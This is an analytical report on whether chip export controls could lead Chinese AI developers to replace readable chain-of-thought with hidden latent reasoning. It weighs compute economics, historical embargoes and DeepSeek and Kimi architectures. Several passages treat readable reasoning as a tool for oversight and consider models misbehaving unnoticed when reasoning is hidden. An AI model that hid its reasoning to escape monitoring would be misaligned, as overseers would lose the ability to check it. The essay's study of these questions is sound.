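A developer that expects 5 billion tasks would save a net 2.9 × 10^24 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, with each chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, those operations are worth about $4 million. If F and R add up to $6 million, the developer keeps the written reasoning, but switches if a chip shortage then doubles λ and raises the value of the saving to $8 million.

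A developer that expects only 500 million tasks would use 6 × 10^23 more operations if it switched to hidden reasoning. The chip shortage makes that extra compute harder to spare, so it strengthens the case for written reasoning. A shortage favours hidden reasoning only if the switch saves compute overall.

The number of tasks may matter more than the scarcity of chips. A developer handling 100 million tasks a day reaches 1.3 billion in 13 days, while one handling 1 million a day takes three and a half years and will probably have replaced the model by then. Smuggled chips have resold for up to twice the manufacturer's price, so a doubling of λ is a reasonable guess. But the largest developers may handle a hundred times as many tasks as small ones, so OpenAI, which the controls don't restrict, could have a stronger reason to switch than a Chinese start-up. Developers who publish their weights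 also miss part of the saving. DeepSeek, for example, would pay for the extra training, but cloud companies that run its models on their own chips would get much of the benefit.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a technique narrows the gap between laboratories only if it helps those with little compute much more than those with a lot. Hidden reasoning may widen the gap, since the saving grows with the number of users.

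The assumed drop from 10,000 steps to 2,000 is also uncertain. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) concludes that hidden reasoning is more suitable for problems with efficient solutions and written reasoning for more complex ones. If a task needs 8,000 hidden steps, break-even rises to 5.1 billion tasks. The same is true if the developer first trains the model to write 4,000 tokens instead of 10,000, because hidden reasoning then removes only another 2,000 steps. Shortening the text needs no new architecture, so a developer short of compute has good reason to try that first.

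Hidden reasoning also saves less when the model itself needs less compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and performs about as well as V4-Pro with two-thirds less compute per step. If ΔT falls in proportion, the break-even number of tasks stays the same, but the saving drops from $4 million to $1.3 million, while F and R may not fall.

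A developer that cared nothing about safety would still lose something by giving up readable reasoning. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that developers and customers use it to debug prompts and find out why a model ignores instructions, and that developers also use it to build better misuse detectors. Its author doubts, however, that companies would forgo much more capable models for long to keep readable reasoning for safety's sake.

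### Why hidden steps are expensive to train

In ordinary pretraining, the model can predict the 3rd token and the 2,000th at the same time because the text already exists. It has to compute hidden reasoning steps in order, so it can't start step 2,000 until it has finished step 1,999.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, ran into this problem with Coconut, Meta's method for replacing written reasoning with vectors. Training took one forward pass for each hidden step plus a final one. With 2,000 hidden steps, that would be 2,001 passes in a row, compared with a single pass for ordinary text. Storing earlier results can keep the amount of arithmetic from growing much, but the chips spend more time idle. ΔT should include the computation they could have done in that time.

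Developers can keep chips busy by training on many texts at once. But *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that returns diminish sharply once batches pass a certain size, and that training runs rarely last more than six months. The *AI 2027* forecast, quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, guessed that leading companies hadn't adopted hidden reasoning because the gains were small relative to these training inefficiencies. The recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differs because it repeats layers within a forward pass, which adds arithmetic but still lets training process all the tokens in parallel.

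Researchers have been reducing ΔT by cutting the number of sequential passes needed to train hidden reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that methods like Coconut still need more passes as the number of hidden steps grows, and proposes refining all the steps together in a few rounds. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a similar method for AI agents that operate phones, so the compute needed for training depends on the number of rounds. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains hidden reasoning fully in parallel by giving the model a written target for each piece of reasoning. The developer must therefore have the reasoning as text, and the model learns to produce such text before compressing it, so an overseer might lose less when the reasoning is hidden.

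The largest relevant experiment is in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Its models still write tokens but also pass the top layer's vector back to the bottom. Training was normal for the first 75% of the run and then used two or three parallel passes to approximate the sequential process. The method took 1.28 to 1.5 times the usual training compute, and it adds less than 1% to the compute for each token when the model runs.

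Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, assuming the usual six operations per active parameter per token. An extra 28% to 50% of that would be 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^24 operations, which would move break-even to between 3.5 and 6.2 billion tasks.

However, Wang and colleagues also found that their models matched or approached ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. If that holds at larger scale, the gain in quality offsets the extra training, and ΔT for a model of equal quality is close to zero. Developers with plenty of chips would then want the method too. But the models had only a billion parameters, and it is doubtful that the method reliably shortens written reasoning. The base model often wrote shorter reasoning, but the effect weakened after the team trained it to follow instructions, perhaps because the training examples came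 from models that reasoned entirely in text.

### Does reinforcement learning remove the disadvantage?

In reinforcement learning, a model already generates each attempt one token at a time, so hidden reasoning sacrifices less parallelism. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* therefore predicts that hidden reasoning will become more attractive as developers spend more on post-training. Shorter attempts also save compute during training, and the developer can count these attempts in Q alongside users' tasks.

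Reinforcement learning's share of compute seems to be growing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that it took 17% of the compute in one fully reported development pipeline, excluding training data generation, and predicts that the share will rise. Pretraining still took a large part of that pipeline's compute, whereas Grok 4's was apparently split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

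A compute shortage may slow this shift. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. With a smaller budget, more pretraining was the better use of compute. These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. If the pattern does, a developer short of compute should put a larger share of it into pretraining, where hidden reasoning requires the most compute.

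The sequential problem also affects reinforcement learning. Training software often has to calculate how likely the current model is to produce an attempt that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this in one parallel pass, but a model with hidden feedback has to replay the attempt step by step. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that needs about three parallel passes, but they have not tested it in reinforcement learning.

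### Training chips and serving chips

The inequality so far gives all compute the same value. But hidden reasoning mostly saves compute used to serve users, while ΔT is compute used for training. A shortage of serving compute therefore strengthens the case for cutting readable reasoning, while a shortage of training compute weakens it.

With the original numbers, the developer breaks even at 1.3 billion tasks if both kinds of compute are equally valuable. It needs 2.6 billion tasks to justify the extra training if training compute is worth twice as much as serving compute, but only 640 million if serving compute is worth twice as much as training compute. Before counting F and R, a developer that expects 2 billion tasks would therefore lose from the extra training when training compute is worth twice as much and gain when serving compute is.

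By this logic, the controls discouraged hidden reasoning while Chinese companies could still buy H20s. The later limits on memory and H20 sales encourage it, because each hidden step that replaces several tokens reduces memory traffic, KV cache use and arithmetic.

The opposition is weaker for developers with general-purpose chips such as the H100, because they can move chips between training and serving until an hour of chip time is worth about the same in either use. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad mainly takes away this flexible compute. The rule makes hidden reasoning less attractive to Chinese developers if they were using those chips mostly for training, and more attractive if they were using them mostly to serve users.

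## What did earlier embargoes do to invention in the countries they hit?

In theory, a shortage can draw invention toward the scarce input or away from it. Several past embargoes and blockades show what inventors did in practice, because they suddenly cut an industry off from an input it had been buying. The closest precedent for the AI chip controls is a 2007 rule on exports to China, issued by the same office, BIS.

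### The 2007 rule on exports to China

In June 2007, BIS began requiring a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. American exporters found it hard to tell which Chinese companies had military ties, and many avoided any sale that carried legal risk.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its comparison group on products that BIS dropped while drafting the rule. The draft list covered 77 types of product, and officials removed 18 after public comments and a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007 with companies that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second.

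After the rule, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the second group's. Imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so the companies could not fully replace the American supply. Research activity rose over the years to 2013:

| Activity | Share of companies with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
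| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patents related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Patents on other subjects | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

The percentages look large because the starting points were low. The average company filed roughly 0.24 patents a year before the rule, so a 41.3% rise is one extra patent a year for every ten companies. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their patents related to those goods by 361%, the paper's most striking figure, but they started from about 0.02 a year each, so the increase is one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers.

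### How much of this did the rule cause?

The fall in imports is probably overstated. The first group consists of companies that had imported controlled goods before 2007, and the second of companies that had not. Even without the rule, some companies in the first group would have stopped buying these goods and some in the second would have started, so the first group's imports would have appeared to fall relative to the second's. Liu and colleagues also compare products within the same company, which avoids this problem. Those estimates also point to a fall, but they are much less precise.

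The two groups also bought different things. The controlled list includes jet engines, computers, telephone switching equipment, lasers, optical fibre and computer-controlled machine tools. The dropped list includes multimeters, textile machinery, glass rods and laboratory reagents. Officials kept products on the list mainly for their military value. China's government had its own reasons to want such products made at home, and in 2006 it had adopted a 15-year plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Companies that used jet engines and lasers might have stepped up their research even without an American rule.

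However, research at the affected and unaffected companies was not diverging before 2007. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar unaffected one, the rise in patents held up, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. In another test, they weighted the comparison companies so that their history resembled that of the affected ones. The estimates were still positive, but many lost significance, partly because the method needs complete records, which excludes most of the data. The rise in patents related to controlled goods held up in both tests, so it is the most dependable result.

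Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. A company can file one to claim a subsidy or block a rival, and a patent on a jet engine part doesn't mean that anyone has built a good jet engine. The filings also include utility models, a lesser kind of patent that Chinese examiners check only lightly. But the number of full invention patents later granted rose too, so the increase was not all low-quality filings. Despite the increase in patents, the affected companies' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

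The study can't distinguish patents on substitutes for the controlled goods from patents on ways to use less of them, because a patent "related" to machine tools could be either. The affected companies also added nearly four times as many patents on other subjects as on the controlled goods, perhaps because they moved into different products.

The suppliers look more like makers of substitutes, since they seem to have concentrated on the controlled goods and their total patenting did not detectably rise. But the tax records that link suppliers to customers begin only in 2014. A company that had invented a good replacement by 2013 was more likely to be supplying the affected firms in 2014, so part of the 361% may come from counting suppliers that had already succeeded.

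A second study reached a similar conclusion. According to a commentary by CEPA, a Washington think tank, the study concluded that American controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Some increase in invention after 2007 seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

The American Civil War gives better evidence on the direction of invention. In 1860 Britain's cotton mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The war, including the Union navy's blockade of southern ports, then cut the American supply, and the mills' output fell by as much as half. Only India could replace American cotton on a large scale. Indian cotton was dirty and had short fibres, and its small seeds clung so tightly that American gins, the machines that remove seeds,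 tended to cut up the fibres.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, sorted British cotton preparation and spinning patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of technology. Three types dealt with the faults of Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and cleaning packed cotton, and devices for removing dirt during carding (combing the fibres before spinning). Before the American Civil War, these three accounted for 4% to 6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Compared with the other 19 types, patenting in these three roughly tripled.

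The comparison is cleaner than the one for 2007 because the size of the war surprised people at the time, the British government barely intervened in the market, and both groups of technologies served the same industry. Only three types of technology were affected, so chance could still have played a part, but the result was statistically significant even under a very cautious test. The increase was not just in worthless filings, because the number of patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years (fewer than one in five) rose at least as much, though that result is less certain.

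The new machines also reached the mills. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had made no gins before the war, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that in 1862 about 22% of the weight of Indian cotton was lost as waste, compared with 9.6% for other cotton. By 1866–68 the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%.

Inventors put their extra effort into making Indian cotton, the available substitute, work rather than into using less American cotton. In theory, invention follows the input that has become more plentiful if the two inputs replace each other easily, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is above 1. One earlier estimate for the two kinds of cotton is 1.96, and Hanlon's own estimates are higher but imprecise. Market size also mattered. Brazil and Egypt sent more cotton during the war too, but contemporaries thought these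 supplies too small to justify new machinery. The prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton fell relative to American cotton and stayed low, while the relative price of Indian cotton recovered as the new machines came into use.

A Chinese AI developer that can't get enough Nvidia chips may respond in the same way, by rewriting its software for Huawei's chips. This takes a lot of engineering but doesn't require changing how the model reasons. DeepSeek's work to train models over the H800's slow links was this kind of invention.

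### Rare earths after 2010

In July 2010 China, which mined nearly all the world's rare earths, cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts, batteries and lasers. Their prices rose between 10 and 45 times and stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and lifted the quotas.

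Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much of each rare earth it used and how hard that rare earth was to replace. They used a language model to identify patents that made better use of rare earths or avoided them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than another had 7.4% more such patents after 2010, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. In China, where manufacturers still had access to rare earths, exposure had no clear effect on patents. This makes it less likely that the increase elsewhere came from a worldwide trend in the exposed industries.

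Here inventors did look for ways to use less of the scarce input, rare earths. A Korean company, Daesung Electric, patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and cited the price rise as its reason. Toyota, Honda, General Motors and others announced efforts to make products with less rare earth or none. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is well below 1 in many industries, which is when the theory predicts this response. But they infer the elasticity partly from the patents themselves, which weakens the result as evidence for the theory.

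The total response was probably larger than 7.4%, which also looks small beside a tenfold rise in price, because the comparison between industries leaves out any increase they all shared. But the response didn't end dependence on China, which still dominated rare-earth mining and processing fifteen years later. In October 2025 China imposed far-reaching new controls on rare-earth exports to every country, as IFP described.

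The study counts a magnet that needs less neodymium and a motor that needs no magnet as the same kind of invention. Its results therefore can't show whether a developer short of chips would stop using written reasoning or find a way to do it with less compute.

### Copying and falling behind

Some industries that lost access to foreign technology invented little. Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers. France responded mainly by trying to get around the ban. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) reports that the French state commissioned industrial spies, paid British machine builders to move to France and covered the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. One mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain.

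The French got the blueprints but had much less access to the practical knowledge that British workers had learned on the job. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies (early machines that spun several threads at once) to Britain's 18,000. When Napoleon closed the Continent to British goods in 1806, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

Juhász studied how French spinning changed after the blockade made British yarn harder to get. The blockade let more goods through in the south, where the British navy was strong, than in the north. British cloth and yarn bound for northern France had to take long detours through places such as Gothenburg or Gibraltar. The average distance from London to a French district rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with each kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land.

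Districts where the distance grew more added more mechanical spindles between 1803 and 1812. A district at the 75th percentile of the increase is predicted to have added more capacity than one at the 25th, by about as much as the average district had in total at the end of the blockade. Much of the change lasted. Each spindle that a district gained through the blockade was associated with about three more spindles in 1840 and five or six more in 1887.

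The technology that spread in France was British, and French manufacturers had to learn how to use it. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) links the slow gains from mechanised spinning in France to trial and error in reorganising production. The blockade also differed from the chip controls because it kept out a competitor's finished product rather than depriving French spinners of an input. Its closest counterpart today is the protected market that Huawei gains when its customers can't buy from Nvidia. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that such arguments for protection really only work for countries behind the technological frontier. China's chipmakers fit that description better than its model developers do.

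Soviet computing gives less support to the idea that embargoes inspire invention. From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and electronics to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Soviet engineers designed capable machines, such as the BESM-6 of the late 1960s. But the government then decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, largely to run software already written for IBM machines. The Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet intelligence and front companies also obtained Western designs, parts and equipment, yet Soviet computers fell further behind Western ones.

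The controls were only one reason for this. Central planning gave factories little incentive to make reliable components or to serve users well, and the Soviet Union might have lagged even if it could have bought whatever it wanted. The many stories of Soviet programmers getting remarkable results from slow machines may well be true, but they don't show that these programmers invented more than they would have on better computers.

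American officials saw a similar pattern in Huawei's Chinese-made phone chips in 2024. They argued that the chips were years behind, costly to produce and possibly made with illegally obtained American technology, according to CEPA.

Copying changes the prediction for AI, because a developer that responds to a shortage by imitating the leaders will also imitate how readable their models are. Such a developer will probably keep its models' reasoning in text if American laboratories do, and will switch to hidden reasoning if they switch, for reasons that have little to do with chips.

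### Costs that fell on other people

A developer that hides its model's reasoning saves compute, but users and the public bear much of the harm if the model misbehaves unnoticed. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. For the claim about export controls, it matters whether earlier shortages led to substitutes that did more harm to outsiders. The historical studies measure patents, spindles, prices and exports, so they would mostly miss such harm.

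Obvious defects in Indian cotton, such as dirt and seeds, cost the mills that bought it money, so inventors could earn money by fixing them. Weavers, however, bore the harm to their own health. In 1888 a member of Parliament asked the Home Secretary about harm to Lancashire workers from "over-sizing", the heavy use of the paste that coats threads before weaving. The answer, recorded in Hansard, also covered steam that mills released into the weaving sheds. The government had urged better ventilation in 1883 after an official report, but factory inspectors still had very limited power to enforce it.

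The cotton shortage may not have caused these practices. Cottontown's *After the Cotton Famine*, a local history of Blackburn, says that steam made the cloth easier to weave and was bad for the weavers, but it links the use of steam to cloth made for the Indian market, not to Indian raw cotton. Even if the shortage did cause these practices, patent counts would have recorded only the better machines.

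The rare-earth substitutes had drawbacks that buyers could see. Ferrite magnets can replace rare-earth magnets in electric-car motors but would make the motors about 30% heavier, according to industry figures that Alfaro and colleagues cite. Carmakers have to consider the added weight because heavier cars are harder to sell. The substitutes may have benefited outsiders, though. Rare-earth processing is toxic and most of the mines contain radioactive thorium, so motors that need no rare earths reduce the harm to people who live near the mines.

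The 2007 rule covered goods whose hidden defects can be dangerous, including parts for jet engines and aircraft navigation instruments. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the Chinese replacements were less safe. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify a bad engine, so the manufacturer bears some of the risk, but almost no regulator can yet refuse to certify an AI model on the grounds that nobody can read its reasoning.

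The evidence from French spinning is of little help here. Juhász measured capacity, productivity and industrial output, but not conditions in the new mills. The machines may have harmed French workers, but Britain had adopted the same machines without a blockade.

The clearest case of an embargo favouring a technology with a large externality is probably South Africa's production of fuel from coal. The country greatly expanded it in the 1970s and early 1980s, when oil exporters were cutting off supplies over apartheid. It was scaling up German chemistry from the 1920s rather than inventing something new. The process emits far more carbon dioxide than refining crude oil, and the complex at Secunda became one of the largest single sources of carbon dioxide in the world. The planners wanted a secure supply of fuel and paid almost nothing for the emissions.

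South Africa shows that an embargo can have the kind of side effect that the AI claim describes, but not that embargoes usually do. A shortage gives inventors a reason to save the scarce input, but no reason to care how their methods affect outsiders. That effect depends on which technique is cheapest, and it was bad with coal and probably good with magnets. To predict how a chip shortage would affect oversight, one has to know which ways of saving compute work best.

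### What carries over to AI

These cases make it plausible that the chip controls led to some extra invention, and they suggest how long such a response takes. Patents for machinery for Indian cotton peaked in the third year of the war, and the Chinese companies affected by the 2007 rule increased their research within two years. AI developers release new models more often than Victorian engineers redesigned cotton gins, so any response to the controls of 2022 and 2023 should have been visible by 2025.

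Inventors can respond even to an embargo that may not last. Some people in Britain expected the American Civil War to damage the South's cotton production permanently, and manufacturers treated China's rare-earth quotas as permanent or likely to return. Chinese developers therefore still have reason to prepare for the next chip restriction, even though American policy changes often.

The inventive response to a shortage may also fade when the shortage ends. Patenting for Indian cotton returned to normal within two years of the war's end, and by the late 1870s Indian cotton's share of British imports was back at its old level. The surge in rare-earth patents ended after China lifted its quotas in 2015. If chip controls pushed a developer into hidden reasoning that was otherwise a poor choice, the developer might return to written reasoning once chips were plentiful. This isn't certain, because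 an industry can keep what it has learned to do well, as French spinning did.

AI researchers need chips, the restricted good, for their experiments, which sets AI apart from all these cases. Inventors could design a better gin without American cotton, for example. The historical estimates may therefore exaggerate how much extra invention to expect in AI.

This kind of statistical study would also be very hard to repeat for AI. Liu and colleagues had records of more than 10,000 companies and found that the share filing any patents rose by 2.8 percentage points. China has perhaps a dozen leading model developers, so the same rise would amount to about a third of one company, which is too small to detect. The evidence therefore has to come from what particular developers built and the reasons they gave.

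## What have Chinese developers built to save compute, and were the controls the reason?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' weights and describe their designs in detail, so outsiders can tell which resource each technique saves. The controls made fast links between chips scarce from October 2022, arithmetic speed from October 2023, and memory from December 2024. If a technique saves something that Chinese developers could still buy freely when they invented it, the controls are a less likely reason for it.

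| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Main savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Smaller KV cache, 8-bit training, hidden communication time |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Compressed sparse attention, 4-bit experts |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Linear attention in most layers |
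| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 4-bit KV cache shared between layers |

All four are mixture-of-experts models, which is why they use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800's slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. To sell these chips in China, Nvidia had slowed NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), says the reduction was "for regulatory compliance".

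Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on the links between chips. Each expert layer of V3 has 256 experts spread over many chips, and every token goes to eight of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. The token's vector has to travel to those chips and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this travel would have taken about as long as the computation.

DeepSeek's engineers gave up tensor parallelism, a common training method in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues explain that it was inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth. The engineers also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token's vector crosses the slow network between servers once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. A scheduling method called DualPipe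 hides most of the remaining delay by letting the chips compute on one batch of text while the data for another batch travel. During training, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication instead of arithmetic.

V3's other savings have little to do with the links between chips. An ordinary model stores separate keys and values for each attention head, one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel in each layer. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values of all the heads from it. "Latent" here describes the storage format, and V3 still has to write out long reasoning. V3's cache of these vectors takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the cache in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 9 gigabytes instead of 66, and an H800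 has only 80 gigabytes of memory.

DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers. These take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed of the arithmetic, but rounding errors accumulate. In DeepSeek's test, the chip's built-in 8-bit method could be off by nearly 2% when adding up 4,096 products. The training software therefore moves the running total to more precise registers after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

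Training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That widely quoted figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

### How DeepSeek-V4 handles a million tokens

V3 compares each new token with every earlier one. In a text of a million tokens, those comparisons use most of the compute. V4 replaces them in about half of its layers with compressed sparse attention, which works as follows in the larger version, V4-Pro:

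1. The layer computes a cache entry for every token, along with weights for averaging the entries.
2. It merges the entries in groups of four. Each merged entry is a weighted average that also draws on the group before it. A million tokens leave 250,000 merged entries.
3. A small scoring network, the indexer, compares the current token with every merged entry, using short vectors and 4-bit arithmetic.
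4. The layer picks the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and skips the others.
5. It then performs ordinary attention over those 1,024 entries and the last 128 tokens, which it keeps unmerged.

The score of entry s for the current token t is

I(t,s) = Σ_h w(t,h) · max(0, q(t,h) · k(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's 64 heads. The query vector q(t,h) is computed from the current token for head h, k(s) is the key of the merged entry, and w(t,h) is the weight of head h for that token.

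Suppose an agent needs a file name it read 600,000 tokens ago. The name is in one or two of the 250,000 entries, and this layer can use it only if those entries score among the top 1,024. Otherwise, the model has to rely on other layers. Most of those merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries, so they cover the whole text but in less detail.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per token and 10% as much KV cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it uses more parameters. The savings are smaller on short texts, where attention doesn't account for most of the computation.

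V4 also stores its experts' weights in 4 bits. This saves memory but doesn't yet save time, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4. Its new software divides the experts into small groups and starts computing as soon as the first group's data arrive. It runs the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without this overlap. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is now enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second, so a chip doing 1,000 trillion operations per second would need links of about 163 gigabytes per second, less than the H800's NVLink carries in each direction.

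### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the cost of reading

An agent that repairs software may read hundreds of files and write a few lines, so its developer pays mostly for reading. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but most of a prompt goes through only the first 20. The model can skip the upper layers for that text because their long-range cache entries come from the output of layer 20, rather than from their own intermediate results as is normal. It therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each it writes.

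DeepSeek also let layers share their caches. Some layers compute their own merged entries, some reuse an earlier layer's entries but score them again, and some reuse both the entries and the choice of which ones to read. Sharing and 4-bit storage together reduce the long-range cache to 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes in V3's format. Generating a token at the end of a million-token text takes only a quarter more arithmetic than at the end of a 4,000-token text.

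The model has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. When the model runs, the tables can stay in the server's ordinary memory, which leaves more of the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) free.

### Kimi K3 and linear attention

Moonshot AI went further in most of K3's layers and removed the growing cache altogether. According to Kimi's model card, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Such a layer keeps a matrix of fixed size, S, however long the text becomes. With each new token, it fades the old contents a little and then makes a correction:

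S_new = S_old + β · k · (v − S_oldᵀk)ᵀ

S_old is the matrix after fading, k is the token's key, v is its value, and β controls the size of the correction. The product S_oldᵀk is the value the matrix currently returns for that key. If the matrix links a meeting to Tuesday and the text moves the meeting to Thursday, the layer adds the difference between the new value and the old one, so Thursday replaces Tuesday, whereas an ordinary cache would keep both.

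A fixed-size matrix can't hold every detail of a million tokens, and K3's other 24 layers still use latent attention, with a cache that grows as the context gets longer. The model's total cache grows at about a quarter of the rate it would if every layer kept a growing cache.

*Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on the method, presents it as the first hybrid of this kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons. Another developer's results give some support to the claim that the method performs well while using less compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing an older linear method with Moonshot's raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

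K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token and stores its weights in 4 bits. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, reports that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of the previous model, K2, because of improvements in training and data as well as architecture.

Even with these savings, Moonshot's K3 is not a small or cheap model. It uses more than twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro and costs $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) notes that K3 was not priced as a discount substitute for American models, as DeepSeek's R1 was. Evidently, a chip shortage doesn't force a developer to use less compute per answer if it thinks a larger model is worth more.

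### Signs of the controls

DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism is the clearest case of the controls shaping a developer's methods. Its engineers say they avoided it because the H800's NVLink was slow, and it was slow only because of American export rules.

The four-server limit would also have helped on an H100 cluster, though commentators often describe it as a workaround for the H800. The limit reduces traffic between servers, where the network runs at 50 gigabytes per second per chip with either chip. NVLink, which connects chips inside a server, is four times as fast as that network on the H800 and would be nine times as fast on the H100, so passing data on inside a server would have been even more attractive with H100s. The controls probably influenced the exact numbers in the design more than the idea of a limit.

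DeepSeek has also said directly that regulation limited its hardware. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed could connect 16,384 chips, but that they deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They also calculate how much slow links limit a model's output speed. The time spent moving data over the network between servers limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each request. The limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 newer chips with fast links. Both numbers are theoretical best cases. The controls barred Chinese developers from buying such racks, which gives them a reason to want shorter outputs besides reducing computation.

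By V4, the shortage had become one of chips for running models. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters, reports that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much to use as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered more of its new machines. The company warned of limited throughput until then, according to the South China Morning Post. These statements show that DeepSeek was short of chips, but because they concern the price and supply of a finished model, they don't show that the shortage determined its design.

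Both developers have made their models run on other chips besides Nvidia's. DeepSeek tested V4's communication software on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend processors. It is less clear how much it used Ascend chips for training. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it had used them to train the model, while The Daily Star mentions them only for part of V4-Flash's training. The Daily Star also reports that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had used Nvidia's chips too.

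*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek chose a 4-bit format for the indexer because many kinds of chip support it, although other formats had been more accurate in its experiments. A company that could count on Nvidia's newest chips would have had less reason to give up that accuracy. Moonshot chose the same family of formats for K3, also for compatibility. It ran some of K3's published tests on H20s instead of the H100s that the tests specify, evidently because H20s were what it had at hand.

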